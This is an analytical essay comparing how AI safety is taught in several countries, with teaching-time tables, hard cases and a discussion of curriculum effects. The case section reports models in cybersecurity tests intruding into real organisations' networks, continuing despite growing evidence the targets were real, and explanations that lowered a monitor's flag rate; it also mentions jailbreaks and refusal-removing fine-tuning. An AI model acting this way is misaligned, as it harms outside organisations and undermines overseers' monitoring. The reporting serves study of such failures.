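| Organisations that use AI carelessly or unfairly | Privacy, fairness, audits, law, uses in courts, health care and education | 5–10 |

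In weeks 7 and 8, students learn to measure bias, compare data-protection laws, and consider why a very capable system might seek power. Panels and recorded discussions fill the last two weeks. The outline doesn't show whether the lecturers connect these topics or teach them one after another. Kumaraguru and colleagues divide risks into "imminent" and "long-term", with goal misspecification in the first group and misgeneralisation in the second. That division is hard to defend, since the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, an ordinary research system, had already learned the wrong goal.

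The clearest local addition is India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which students study alongside the GDPR and the EU's AI Act. The outline also lists the "Indian context" as a topic. It does not mention caste or Indian languages, although either could come up under bias.

The course had 11,880 enrolments, and 5,114 people (43%) registered for the exam, about 79 times the size of Barak's first class at Harvard. Registration closed on 16 August, less than four weeks after the course started, so the 5,114 figure shows how many people intended to take the exam, not how many finished. The supervised exam counts for 75% of the final score and weekly assignments for the rest, with no marks for a project. An exam is a practical way to assess thousands of people, but a project gives more evidence that a student can find a fault in a real model.

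Other colleges can adopt the course without hiring a specialist. SIT's *Scheme and Syllabus VII to VIII Sem AIDS* (2026) lists it as a suggested online elective for students of AI and data science, alongside ethical hacking and cryptography.

Indian lecturers who write their own courses often combine the same subjects. IIT Kanpur's *Course Proposal ISXXX Ethics in AI* has 14 lectures, with three on alignment, three on policy, and two each on the basics, the risks of models, ethical principles, and transparency, but its summary gives the aim as training people to find and remove bias. Keswani, in *COL 8381/864*, sorts problems by where they arise, and so does not have to decide which harms are near and which are distant. The first eight weeks cover faults in how developers build a system, and the rest cover what happens when an institution uses AI to help or replace its decision-makers.

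IIIT Hyderabad's *RSAI Course Materials*, which include student projects from spring 2026, list only four modules: AI capabilities and risks, adversarial robustness, transparency, and artificial general intelligence. Privacy, fairness and law have no modules of their own, although law was the clearest Indian addition to the national course. The materials direct students to MATS, one of the research programmes that the *AI Safety Atlas* prepares readers for.

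### Africa, Buenos Aires and Singapore

*ILINA 4.0. Seminar Schedule & Syllabus*, by Cecil Abungu, sets out a twelve-week seminar, probably from 2025, for an African programme. The programme aims to help talented Africans into work on existential risk from AI, according to its *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*. The seminar starts with how a computer works, and week 3 covers whether frontier models could cause a catastrophe, including whether people overstate the danger. The next six classes cover companies' safety policies, audits, the evidence needed for stricter rules, computing power, access to information, and legal liability. The last three teach social science research.

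The required readings include a British government paper on frontier risks, several articles of the EU's AI Act, and a Canadian case about an airline chatbot that misled a passenger about fares. Abungu tells students that the class will refer most often to the United States and the EU. A paper he co-wrote on why countries of the Global South should care about advanced AI is only a suggested reading.

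This choice is reasonable because the companies that build frontier models answer mainly to governments elsewhere. But a graduate who advises an African ministry will need to know what the ministry can do about a company with no office in the country, and they won't learn that from foreign statutes.

The University of Cape Town wants to base its AI safety work on local harms. *About the Hub*, from the university's African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, gives priority to AI-generated fake content and disinformation, especially when they harm women and girls. The university plans an interdisciplinary honours course on African AI safety, a second on the mathematics of safety, and a curriculum in AI diplomacy for policymakers. The hub's organisers want Africans to shape international debates instead of "simply responding to external frameworks". Canadian and British government bodies fund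 the project.

The Global Center on AI Governance, a partner in the Cape Town hub, advertises a separate course on the economics of AI in Africa, which covers labour, markets and power. The African Observatory on Responsible Artificial Intelligence launched the course with the University of the Witwatersrand. As in Japan, a student who mainly fears unemployment may find more about it outside the safety courses.

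In Argentina, the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) makes few changes to the course it imports. Participants work through BlueDot's alignment course online for two or three hours a week, then meet on Friday afternoons for two and a half hours to discuss it. The programme has nine of these sessions, plus four for a small project with a mentor. Participants need good English. The published description adds no risks specific to Argentina, though the discussions may. The organisers mainly provide a room, a timetable and people to discuss the material with, which may matter a good deal to someone who would otherwise give up on an online course.

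Students can continue through a related scholarship. According to BAISH, it pays advanced students $600 a month for six months of part-time research, plus a computing budget.

Singapore has more of its own teaching staff and policy to draw on. The National University of Singapore (NUS) course *UTS2891 Complex AI issues confronting Singapore and the World* examines how the country balances new technology against ethical and regulatory concerns. It covers bias, privacy, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons, misaligned goals and excessive reliance on AI. NUS offers it at Acacia College, a residential college devoted to AI, whose first intake was 220 students, according to the university's *Reprogrammed for Tomorrow* (2026). Students in another course at the college visited the headquarters of Grab, a Singaporean ride-hailing and delivery company, to see how its staff use algorithms.

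A seven-lesson online course from AI Singapore, a national programme, is closer to the European teaching on trustworthy AI. Several local academics teach it, including the law professor Simon Chesterman. Safety and security share one lesson, while fairness, accountability and transparency each have their own. The policy content is the main Singaporean element of both courses, since the risks they list would be familiar to students in Europe or the United States.

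### Free courses, bootcamps and company curricula

Non-profits spread their materials by giving them away and helping local groups teach them. CeSIA lists courses that have used its *AI Safety Atlas*, including an eight-week programme by AI Safety India and ML4Good's first intensive short courses, or bootcamps, in Asia and Latin America. ML4Good ran an eleven-day bootcamp in Colombia in April 2025. According to *ML4Good Colombia applications open to LatAm participants*, it offered people with some coding experience quick training in deep learning, an overview of safety research and contacts in the field.

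AI Safety Collab, another network that teaches from the Atlas, ran its first Spanish-language group of 2026 in February and March. Osmani, in Spain, led it online with a colleague in Mexico. Students can discuss difficult ideas without using English, though translation does not change which ideas they discuss.

Local organisers can also assemble a course from many free sources. AI Safety Hub Nigeria's *APEx Programme* draws on BlueDot, the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the discussion site LessWrong and several research programmes. Participants finish with a career plan. The organisers promise a framing specific to Nigeria and Africa, but the sources they name are foreign.

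Companies have money to reach more universities. AIMS South Africa's *The programme* describes a scheme, funded by Google's charitable arm, that trains lecturers to teach a local version of a Google DeepMind curriculum. The scheme is due to reach 30 African universities by the end of 2028. The curriculum is a general introduction to AI, so it may influence what students think AI is for before they encounter any definition of safety.

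### China's workshops for developing countries

China works mainly through governments. AI Safety in China (2025) reports that China and Zambia founded a "Group of Friends" on AI capacity-building at the United Nations in 2024. Its second meeting, in May 2025, drew representatives of more than 70 countries and international organisations. Later that month, China's foreign ministry brought 37 people from 35 developing countries to Tsinghua University in Beijing for a six-day workshop. The ministry had held a similar workshop in Shanghai in September 2024.

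One person per country can pass on contacts and policy ideas but can't train many engineers. Those people would have to set up courses at home to reach students. China and Zambia have also surveyed UN members about what they want from the group and plan regular exchanges of policy and knowledge.

AI Safety in China found few published details of how the programme works. Without a timetable or reading list, outsiders can't tell whether the visitors learned to protect models, control content, regulate companies or prevent catastrophe. China presents the programme as a contrast to American restrictions on technology, which explains its diplomatic purpose. But a government could send someone to Beijing for cheap models and training without adopting a Chinese idea of *anquan*.

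### Whose priorities?

In *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a Brazilian researcher sets out the complaint about imported courses. Public debate about AI in the region is mostly about bias, jobs, surveillance and dependence on foreign companies. Some critics share Timnit Gebru's objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The researcher puts catastrophic risk first but takes this criticism seriously, particularly about funding. Coefficient Giving has been the main funder of safety training in the region, and the researcher estimates its grants at roughly $800,000. Local universities may hesitate to join a field that seems to belong to an American foundation.

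Funding affects which courses exist, because a group that wants to teach catastrophic risk can apply to a foundation that already supports BlueDot and the Atlas. This doesn't prove that anyone dictated a syllabus. The researcher found no funding specifically for safety at the national science councils of Brazil, Argentina, Chile and Mexico. Two of the best-known programmes, Condor Camp and a fellowship in Mexico City, have closed.

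The researcher proposes digesting foreign ideas instead of copying or refusing them, and calls this *antropofagia*, or cultural cannibalism, a term from the Brazilian modernists of the 1920s. One foreign idea that could be treated this way is "gradual disempowerment", the slow loss of human influence, which BlueDot has also taught about. Latin American writers have long described something similar in their countries' dependence on foreign technology, so a teacher in São Paulo could use the idea to connect loss of control with a familiar political problem.

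Language is a stronger example, because local researchers can find faults that foreign developers miss. Researchers at the Federal University of Goiás built MiJaBench, which attacks models in English and Portuguese with harmful requests about different minority groups. They found that how often a model refuses can change sharply with the group. An average can hide this difference. If a model refuses 98% of hateful requests about nine groups but only 40% about a tenth, its overall refusal rate is still about 92%. The team applied red-teaming, a method that imported courses teach, to a problem that matters to Brazilians and to anyone who relies on the model's safeguards.

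Defenders of shared materials can also point to people who would otherwise have had no way into the field. In *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*, Gomez, Barahona and Duarte describe a research contest with 216 entries. At their site in Bogotá, 33 people came on the first day and 25 submitted a report, most of them with no experience of safety research. Colombian teams won three of the six prizes, but the organisers had reserved three for Latin America, so this shows that Colombians did well against other Latin American teams, not the whole field. Judging by its title, one winning project studied how models infer that someone is Colombian.

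Ten fellows in Cape Town spent three months researching cooperation between AI systems, with mentors from Google DeepMind, the University of Toronto and MIT, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*.

These programmes are evidence that free materials and foreign mentors let more people take part. They are weaker evidence that participants choose what the field studies, since doing that usually takes a salary and several years. The Brazilian researcher found no university laboratory in Latin America devoted to technical alignment, and says that without one, work from weekend contests in Buenos Aires never grows into a research programme.

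## The definitions compared by teaching time and on four hard cases

Teachers who borrow from several countries often mix the definitions of AI safety, and even specialised courses include a class or two from outside their main subject. Counting chapters and classes makes it easier to judge how large the differences are. Concrete cases can show whether the definitions lead to different decisions, which a count cannot.

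### How the count works

Seven materials have contents lists detailed enough to count. The Fudan textbook by Jiang and colleagues and Northeastern's *CY 4100* (Oprea, 2025) mainly teach attacks. *CS 690S* (Niekum, 2026) and the BlueDot Impact course teach alignment. Hendrycks's textbook and Barak's autumn 2025 course cover danger to society. The 17-week plan by Weuts and colleagues represents teaching about rights and law.

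Each chapter, class, unit or week goes into one of six categories, according to its main subject.

- *Attacks*: how people corrupt, fool or steal models and data, and how engineers stop them.
- *Alignment*: how to give a system the objective people intend, and how to check what it has learned.
- *Catastrophe*: dangers to a whole society and the pressures that produce them.
- *Rights and law*: discrimination, ethics and legal duties.
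- *Governance*: company rules, public policy, and the economic effects that policy has to deal with.
- *Background*: introductions, reviews and the basics of machine learning.

Each unit is categorized by its title, or by its listed topics and readings if the title is unclear. Units that are still unclear count as background. The count excludes project work, student presentations, careers sessions and one guest lecture with no announced topic. It was made for this reference, and another reader would categorize some units differently.

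| Material | Counted | Attacks | Alignment | Catastrophe | Rights and law | Governance | Background | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 11 chapters | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Oprea | 19 classes | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Niekum | 24 classes | 2 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| BlueDot Impact | 7 units | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hendrycks | 8 chapters | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
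| Barak | 12 classes | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Weuts and colleagues | 14 weeks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

Attacks make up 64% of the Fudan book's chapters and 79% of Oprea's classes, while alignment makes up 79% of Niekum's. None of Hendrycks's eight chapters is mainly about attacks, though one section of the third chapter deals with robustness.

Twenty of the 95 assignments are doubtful, and nearly half of those are in Hendrycks's book and Barak's course. Hendrycks's chapters on safety engineering and complex systems count as catastrophe because of how he uses them, but much of their content would suit a course on bridges or power stations. His ethics chapter covers law and fairness, but also happiness and moral uncertainty. One of Barak's classes is titled "Emotional Reliance and Persuasion", but it counts as governance because its listed topics are regulation, standards and audits.

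The doubtful units elsewhere are Fudan's chapter on "AI Security Basics", BlueDot's unit on robustness, unlearning and control, and three units each from Oprea, Niekum and Weuts. Oprea's are the classes on the taxonomy of attacks, fine-tuning risks and watermarks. Niekum's are the classes on reinforcement learning, unlearning and "AI risks". The three in the Weuts plan are the weeks on types of failure, which include both bias and reward hacking.

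### Measuring overlap

The overlap between two courses is the smaller of their two shares of teaching time in each category, added up over all categories. It is 100% if both divide their time in the same way and 0% if they have no category in common. The Hendrycks and Barak courses compare as follows.

| Category | Hendrycks | Barak | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 0% | 8.3% | 0% |
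| Alignment | 12.5% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Catastrophe | 50% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Rights and law | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Governance | 12.5% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Background | 12.5% | 25% | 12.5% |
| **Overlap** | | | **54.2%** |

Reclassifying one chapter can change this figure considerably. Hendrycks's chapter on collective action problems counts as catastrophe because it explains AI races, but it could reasonably count as governance. Hendrycks's shares would then be 37.5% catastrophe and 25% governance, and the overlap would rise from 54% to 67%.

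Background material also distorts the measure. The Fudan book and the Weuts plan overlap by 36%, all of it in introductory material. The next table therefore leaves out background and recalculates each share from the remaining units.

| | Oprea | Niekum | BlueDot Impact | Hendrycks | Barak | Weuts and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 94% | 9% | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
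| Oprea | | 15% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 0% |
| Niekum | | | 83% | 19% | 47% | 0% |
| BlueDot Impact | | | | 29% | 50% | 0% |
| Hendrycks | | | | | 51% | 14% |
| Barak | | | | | | 0% |

The textbook from Shanghai and the course from Boston overlap by 94%, while Oprea's and Niekum's courses, both taught in Massachusetts, overlap by 15%. In this small sample, a course's country is a poor guide to its contents. Even a single department may teach more than one definition. UMass Amherst, where Niekum teaches alignment, also has a weekly seminar on models that may be "mis-designed or exploited by adversaries", described in *Computer Science 692PA* (2025).

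The zeros for Weuts and colleagues depend on how their three weeks on types of failure are classified. If those weeks counted as alignment, the plan's overlap with Niekum, BlueDot Impact and Barak would rise to 33% each. High figures can also be misleading. Niekum and BlueDot Impact overlap by 83%, but Niekum starts with machines that copy people, whereas several of BlueDot's early readings are about catastrophe. The count also gives every unit equal weight, although Hendrycks's chapters differ a good deal in length.

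Some courses would hardly fit the table. A Stanford course groups fairness, adversarial weaknesses and "embedding desired behavior in AI" under safety. Barak's 2026 class on "Cyber Capabilities", listed in Windows on Theory's *ML Theory seminar*, is hard to place because the model may be the attacker, as in the first of the four cases.

### An agent that entered real systems

In July 2026 Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The models were told to break into a fictional target and that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) classed the incidents as closer to an operational failure than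 to an alignment failure, because the models arguably had reason to think that everything they reached was part of the exercise.

Six weeks later, Anthropic changed its diagnosis in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which also disclosed a fourth incident. Its researchers had restarted the original runs partway through and changed the evidence the models saw. If a false belief were the only problem, a model that learned the truth should have stopped. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. But Claude Mythos 5 mostly continued as the signs that the network was real became clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

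The four hard cases require a fifth definition, protection of the state, in addition to the four in the count of teaching time. The count has no row for it because national-security courses spend so little time on AI.

| Definition | Who is at fault | What failed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from attackers | Anthropic and its test partner | Isolation of the test | Sealed environments and live monitoring |
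| Pursuit of what people intend | Anthropic, as the models' trainer | The models' judgement about when to stop | Training that rewards a model for giving up an impossible task |
| Prevention of catastrophe | The organisations, and the race that hurries them | Several layers of protection at once | Independent safeguards, outside tests, slower development |
| Rights and law | Whoever had a legal duty to contain the models | The duty to the organisations they entered | Notice, compensation and penalties |
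| Protection of the state | No answer unless the systems matter to national security | Defence of important networks, if any | Stronger defences and reports to the authorities |

The first two diagnoses are compatible. A sealed test would have prevented the incidents no matter how badly the models reasoned, and more careful models would have stopped even with the connection open. Anthropic has adopted both kinds of remedy. It also regrets removing from Mythos 5's training some exercises that reward a model for accepting failure.

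Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks testers to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", not as statements that there is no access. The original prompt described the models' surroundings but gave no instructions for when that description was wrong.

Courses on attacks explain only part of this case. Lin and colleagues analyse a security problem as an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability, and their examples of adversaries are hackers, criminals, states and malicious insiders. Here the adversary was an AI system working for testers who meant no harm. Its reasoning also weakened an ordinary security tool. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's explanations, which said that everything was simulated, and about 50% when researchers hid the explanations.

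The legal answer is unsettled. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the European Union's AI Office sent questions to Anthropic and to OpenAI, one of whose agents had also escaped a test. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, puts the possible fines at up to 3% of yearly sales. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts such tests as research, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. If the lawyers are right, ordinary laws on computer intrusion or negligence might still apply.

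All the evidence about the models' reasoning comes from their developer, Anthropic, which would benefit from finding that the problem was easy to fix. The September diagnosis is more credible than the July one because it is less flattering to Anthropic and rests on experiments. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, wide access to conduct its own investigation.

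### An accurate but biased hiring model

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a company, and 100 in each group are suited to the work. The company's model has the following results.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Suited and accepted | 90 | 60 |
| Suited but rejected | 10 | 40 |
| Unsuited but accepted | 40 | 10 |
| Unsuited and rejected | 860 | 890 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |

The model makes 50 mistakes in each group, so it is equally accurate for both. But it rejects 40% of the suited women and only 10% of the suited men.

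Under the attack-based definition, a system has failed only if someone tampered with the data. Lin and colleagues accept that a system can be secure and still unsafe. Their example is a medical system that is well protected against data breaches but biased.

For a teacher of alignment, the answer depends on what the company wanted. If it wanted to hire suitable people of either sex, its developers chose a poor objective when they trained the model for accuracy alone, and should change it. If the managers privately preferred men, the model did what they intended, so it counts as aligned under a definition that mentions only intentions. Ji, Qiu and colleagues avoid this gap by including human values in the aim of alignment, though that raises the question of whose values count.

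Under the catastrophe-based definition, one company's biased model is too small a problem to count, although it could qualify if most employers bought the same model and a woman it misjudged could not find work anywhere. Hendrycks's textbook has a section on fairness, so its readers would recognise the injustice even if they didn't call it a catastrophe. Defining safety as protection of the state does not cover this case, except perhaps if the model leaked the applicants' records.

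A teacher of rights and law has the clearest answer. The model puts women at a disadvantage, and the employer must show that it had no fairer way to select staff. The employer is at fault, and the supplier may be too. The remedies are redress for the rejected women and a change to the system.

Boston University's *CS 391B* (2025), a course on responsible AI, lists feedback loops among its possible topics, and this company could easily have one. If the company retrains the model only on the performance of people it hired, it will never find out that the 40 women would have done well.

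### A forbidden answer that injures nobody

Suppose someone in China asks a chatbot an ordinary question about a forbidden political subject and gets a true, polite answer. Nobody is hurt.

Under the state-based definition, the provider is at fault because its training or filter let the answer through, and it must block such answers in future. A teacher of attacks would first ask how the user got the answer. An ordinary question is not an attack, but a jailbreak would mean that one of the chatbot's defences had failed.

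In an example of this kind from Ji Xiaoyu's 2026 slides, a jailbroken robot explains why certain people are inept and accuses them of crushing dissent. Asterisks hide who they are. The robot's other answer on the slide explains how to set up an illegal gambling business. To a security engineer, both answers are the same failure because the robot produced text that its filter should have stopped.

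The chatbot disobeyed its developer but gave the user what they wanted, so a teacher of alignment must decide whose intentions come first. Appealing to society's values doesn't settle this, because people in China disagree about politics too, and some cannot say so openly.

Unlike the state, a teacher of rights may conclude that the chatbot did nothing wrong and that the rule is at fault. The remedy would then be to repeal the rule or let a court review it. A single answer is not a catastrophe, but someone who worries about concentrated power might consider the censorship more dangerous than anything the chatbot wrote.

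Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition doesn't resolve this case either. Under it, work on the filter belongs to AI safety if it aims to reduce harm, so the answer depends on whether weaker support for a government is a harm. People judge that by their political convictions, and no test of the model could settle it.

Content rules are also common outside China. Barak's 2025 course had a class on companies' content policies, including how they enforce them, with a lecturer from OpenAI's policy staff. A company might forbid its chatbot to recommend a political party because it fears losing customers. A chatbot that breaks this rule also disobeys its developer without injuring anyone, but most people would call that a product fault, not a threat to safety.

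### Publishing a powerful model's weights

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability). The model is good enough at finding software flaws to help a criminal break into computer networks. Anyone can now download it, run it privately and retrain it.

| Definition | Who is at fault if harm follows | What failed | Remedy |
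|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from attackers | The person who attacks with the model or exploits its weaknesses | Defences that relied on secret weights | Defences that work even when attackers have the weights |
| Pursuit of what people intend | Whoever retrained the model for harm, and perhaps the publisher | Refusals that fine-tuning can remove | Safeguards that survive retraining |
| Prevention of catastrophe | The publisher, and rivals who pressed it to hurry | The ability to undo a mistake | Tests before release, and no release of the most dangerous models |
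| Rights and law | The user, the publisher or both, depending on the law | A clear line of responsibility | Legal duties for publishers and users |
| Protection of the state | The publisher, if a hostile state benefits | Control of a strategic technology | Limits on release |

Lin and colleagues list a model's weights among the assets that security protects. Anthropic says it cut the number of accounts with access to systems that hold its weights, partly because of the risk of theft. But when an owner publishes the weights, nobody has stolen them, even though anyone who downloads them can do everything a thief could. The attack-based definition therefore explains what attackers gain from the release, but it doesn't establish whether the owner was wrong to publish.

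Alignment teachers can argue for or against publishing a model's weights. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, so good behaviour at release doesn't guarantee that later copies will behave well. But outside researchers can study an open model's internals without its developer's permission.

The strongest argument against publication is that it is irreversible. A company that discovers a serious danger in a model running on its own computers can quickly switch it off, but it can't recall copies from strangers. Personal data raises a similar problem, because a person whose details the model has memorised can't realistically get every copy corrected. But publication also lets independent auditors test a model for bias, and lets small countries or companies use it without depending on a foreign supplier.

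People who want to prevent catastrophe disagree about whether to publish the model, as BlueDot Impact's experts did, depending on whether they fear terrorists or concentrated power more. None of the five definitions is enough to decide this, because the answer depends on how much the model would help attackers compared with defenders, and how soon someone else would release an equally capable one.

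### Differences of wording and of substance

Two definitions differ only in wording if people who use them would name the same culprit, failure and remedy in every case. By this test, the difference between "safety" in the Fudan title and "security" in Oprea's is mostly wording, since both teach students to expect an attacker and build a defence. Oprea also calls this subject "trustworthy AI", which European teachers use to mean something much broader. Hendrycks's "proxy gaming" and Niekum's "reward hacking" also mean much the same thing.

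Anthropic's accounts of its incidents differ in both wording and substance. The company wrote of "motivated reasoning" in August and "biased reasoning" in September, which are two names for the same fault. But the change from describing an operational failure to describing misalignment was substantial. Anthropic already planned some further training in July, but retraining matters much more as a remedy if the models' own judgement was at fault.

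The definitions that concern attackers, intentions, catastrophe and rights also share the idea that a good average result does not make a system safe. The average can hide the one input that an attacker finds, a gamed reward, the chance of a rare disaster, or the 40 suitable women whom the hiring model rejected. Teachers of all four definitions therefore have reason to want tests of unusual cases, monitoring after release, and a person with the power to stop the system.

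Even so, their remedies can conflict. Lin and colleagues note that making a system more transparent helps people find its faults but may also show attackers where it is weak, and that training it to resist attacks can make it less accurate or less fair on ordinary inputs. The hiring model's engineers may have to choose between making it harder to fool and making it fairer to women.

The deepest disagreements are about what deserves protection. People who agree on the facts about the forbidden answer can still disagree about whether the chatbot failed, because some count a government's authority among the things AI can harm and others don't.

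## Does a course predict what its students later research?

A course's definition of safety may affect which problems its students later choose to study. Someone who learned from the Fudan textbook might go on to work on backdoors, and someone who took Barak's course might work on deceptive models. Those choices alone would not show that the course was the reason.

- The course reaches people who later become researchers.
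- It changes what they think is important.
- Their beliefs steer their choice of topic, despite the pull of funding, supervisors and employers.
- What they learned still applies once they have enough influence to use it.

A weakness at any step reduces a course's influence on research. Suppose 1,000 students take a course and 100 become researchers. If the course changes the priorities of 30 of those researchers, 15 of the 30 can choose their own topics, and the lessons still apply for nine of the 15, then the course has redirected nine people. These figures are invented, but they show how a popular course could have little influence on research, although nine people might still matter in a small field.

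### Kuhn on textbooks

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, made the best-known argument that teaching determines which problems a field studies. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that scientists in a mature field share a paradigm, a set of accepted achievements that shows them which problems are worth solving and what a solution looks like. Students absorb it mainly by working through standard problems, until they can see a new problem as a variation on one they already solved. Textbooks leave out most of the field's past disputes, so students seldom learn that their predecessors might have asked different questions.

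Teaching about attacks fits this account quite well. Students in both Hangzhou and Boston encounter *BadNets*, and they learn to specify an attacker, run the attack and measure the damage. Ji Xiaoyu lists bias as a kind of attack. Kuhn thought scientists deal with unfamiliar problems in much the same way.

AI safety as a whole fits Kuhn's account less well. Kuhn also described an earlier stage, before a field has a paradigm, when rival schools each start from their own foundations and disagree about which facts matter. Two textbooks on the same subject with hardly any chapters in common look more like that stage. Kuhn was writing about sciences whose students relied on textbooks until their third or fourth year of graduate work. Barak's students read recent papers from the start, and he rearranged much of the first six weeks after teaching the course once. A reading list that changes so quickly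 can't determine which problems a field works on for a generation, though habits of thought may last longer than topics. Ji's lecture, for example, kept the same threat model while its targets changed from spam filters to robots.

Research can also influence courses, since textbooks record what researchers have already done. Jiang at Fudan and Yaodong Yang at Peking University both research the subjects they teach. A university's courses may resemble its papers simply because the same people produced both.

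### Who takes the courses

A large course can supply many of a field's researchers even if almost none of its students go into research. If one in 200 people who enrolled in India's national course later worked on AI safety, that would be 59 researchers, nearly as many as there were students in Barak's first class. The share of students who go into research is therefore a poor measure of a large course's influence.

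Timing is a bigger obstacle to any test. Few universities taught alignment before 2024, and Hendrycks's textbook and Harvard's course are newer still, so most people who published safety research before 2025 must have learned the subject from papers, colleagues, online essays or the first independent programmes. Courses on attacks are older and have had more time to affect research.

### A reform of China's politics textbooks

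Some of the best evidence that a curriculum can change what students believe comes from outside AI. China introduced new high-school politics textbooks province by province between 2004 and 2010. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and ideology*, used the staggered timing to estimate how the books affected students' beliefs. This would have been harder if every province had changed books at once, as usually happens, because the books' influence would be difficult to separate from that of everything else that happened that year.

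Within each province, students who started senior high school one year studied the old material for all three years, and those who started the next year studied the new material. Each group's university entrance exam was based on the material it had studied. The new textbooks matched aims set out in official government documents. For example, they compared state-owned companies to "the pillars that support skyscrapers" and warned that markets alone cause waste and instability.

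The method is called difference in differences. In an invented example, students' trust in officials rises from 3.0 to 3.3 on a five-point scale between two successive year groups in a province that changed its textbooks, and from 3.1 to 3.2 in a province that did not. The rise in the second province suggests that trust in the first would have risen by 0.1 anyway, so the estimated effect of the new textbooks is 0.2.

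Each province switched textbooks once it had trained its teachers and prepared extra materials, so the order was not random and the early provinces may have been richer or better organised. Lasting differences between provinces cancel out in the calculation, and Cantoni and colleagues also allowed for gradual trends within each province. An event that affected only one year group in one province, just as the textbooks changed, could still bias their estimate.

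In spring 2013, researchers emailed every undergraduate at Peking University, and nearly 2,000 (about 18.6%) replied. The students came from 29 provinces and had started senior high school between 2006 and 2009. Nearly 95% recognised the cover of the textbook the researchers expected them to have used.

| Subject | Change among students who used the new textbooks |
|---|---|
| Government officials | More trust, and a belief that bribery was less common and less effective |
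| Democracy | China seemed more democratic, but unrestricted democracy seemed less attractive |
| Free markets | More scepticism |
| National identity and ethnic minorities | No statistically clear change |
| Environment | If anything, less support for protection, contrary to the government's aim |
| Behaviour | Less investment in stocks and bonds, but no clear change in political activity or in cooperation with ethnic minorities |

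Cantoni and colleagues suggest that students may have seen environmental protection as an obstacle to economic growth, another official priority. Students compare a topic with a textbook's other messages, so they won't necessarily give it more weight even if the book emphasizes it. A course that stresses both the dangers of AI and the need to stay ahead of rivals could leave students more worried about the rivals than about the dangers.

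These results suggest that teaching can change beliefs, but an AI safety course would probably have a smaller effect. The politics curriculum was compulsory, lasted three years and counted towards university entrance. BlueDot Impact's technical course is voluntary and takes 30 hours. Students who reached Peking University had done very well in their exams, so they may have absorbed their textbooks more thoroughly than most.

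The weaker results for behaviour matter most here, since choosing a research topic is a behaviour. Cantoni and colleagues point out that the students had few chances to act on their political views. The first-years, for instance, had never had a chance to vote in Beijing. Similarly, a doctoral student whose supervisor assigns the topic would look unaffected by a course even if it had changed their mind.

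### Economics students

Research on economics students shows how easily a selection effect can be mistaken for an effect of teaching. A selection effect here is a difference between students and others that existed before the course began. Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan reported in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993) that economics majors betrayed their partner in a prisoner's dilemma about 60% of the time, compared with 39% for other students. Economics courses teach that a self-interested player should betray their partner, but people who already think that way may be more likely to choose economics.

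Frank and colleagues found some evidence that teaching affects students. Students in other subjects cooperated more in their later years at university, while economics majors hardly changed. They also questioned students at the start and end of a term, and those in a microeconomics class that emphasised game theory became more cynical about honesty than those in an astronomy class.

Later studies used real donations. The University of Zurich asks its students each semester whether they want to contribute to two social funds. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier (2003) found that economics students gave less, but that the gap existed from the beginning and did not grow as they studied. At the University of Washington, Yoram Bauman and Elaina Rose (2011) found the same for economics majors, but non-majors who took economics courses became less likely to give.

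This last result suggests that a course most changes students who did not already share its outlook. If AI safety courses work the same way, a single required class may change ordinary engineers' beliefs more than a specialised fellowship changes its participants' beliefs, even though far more of the fellows go on to do safety research.

### Why counts of alumni do not show an effect

MATS, which pairs trainee researchers with experienced mentors, surveyed early participants for its *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024). Of those who replied, 78% were working on alignment or control, either in a job or independently. The analysis lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British AI Security Institute among alumni's employers. The survey had no comparison group of people who hadn't taken part, and people with successful careers may have been more willing to answer.

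Suppose a programme accepts 100 applicants, and 80 of them later work on AI safety. If 65 would have done so anyway, the programme added 15 people to the field. To estimate that number, the organisers could shortlist 200 equally promising applicants, admit 100 of them by lottery, and follow both groups for several years.

Even if a course admitted applicants by lottery, a later difference between those accepted and those rejected would not show that the teaching caused it. The contacts and grants that BlueDot offers, for example, could account for some of the difference. An accepted applicant may also take a job that a rejected one would have done equally well, in which case the programme has helped that applicant without adding anyone to the field.

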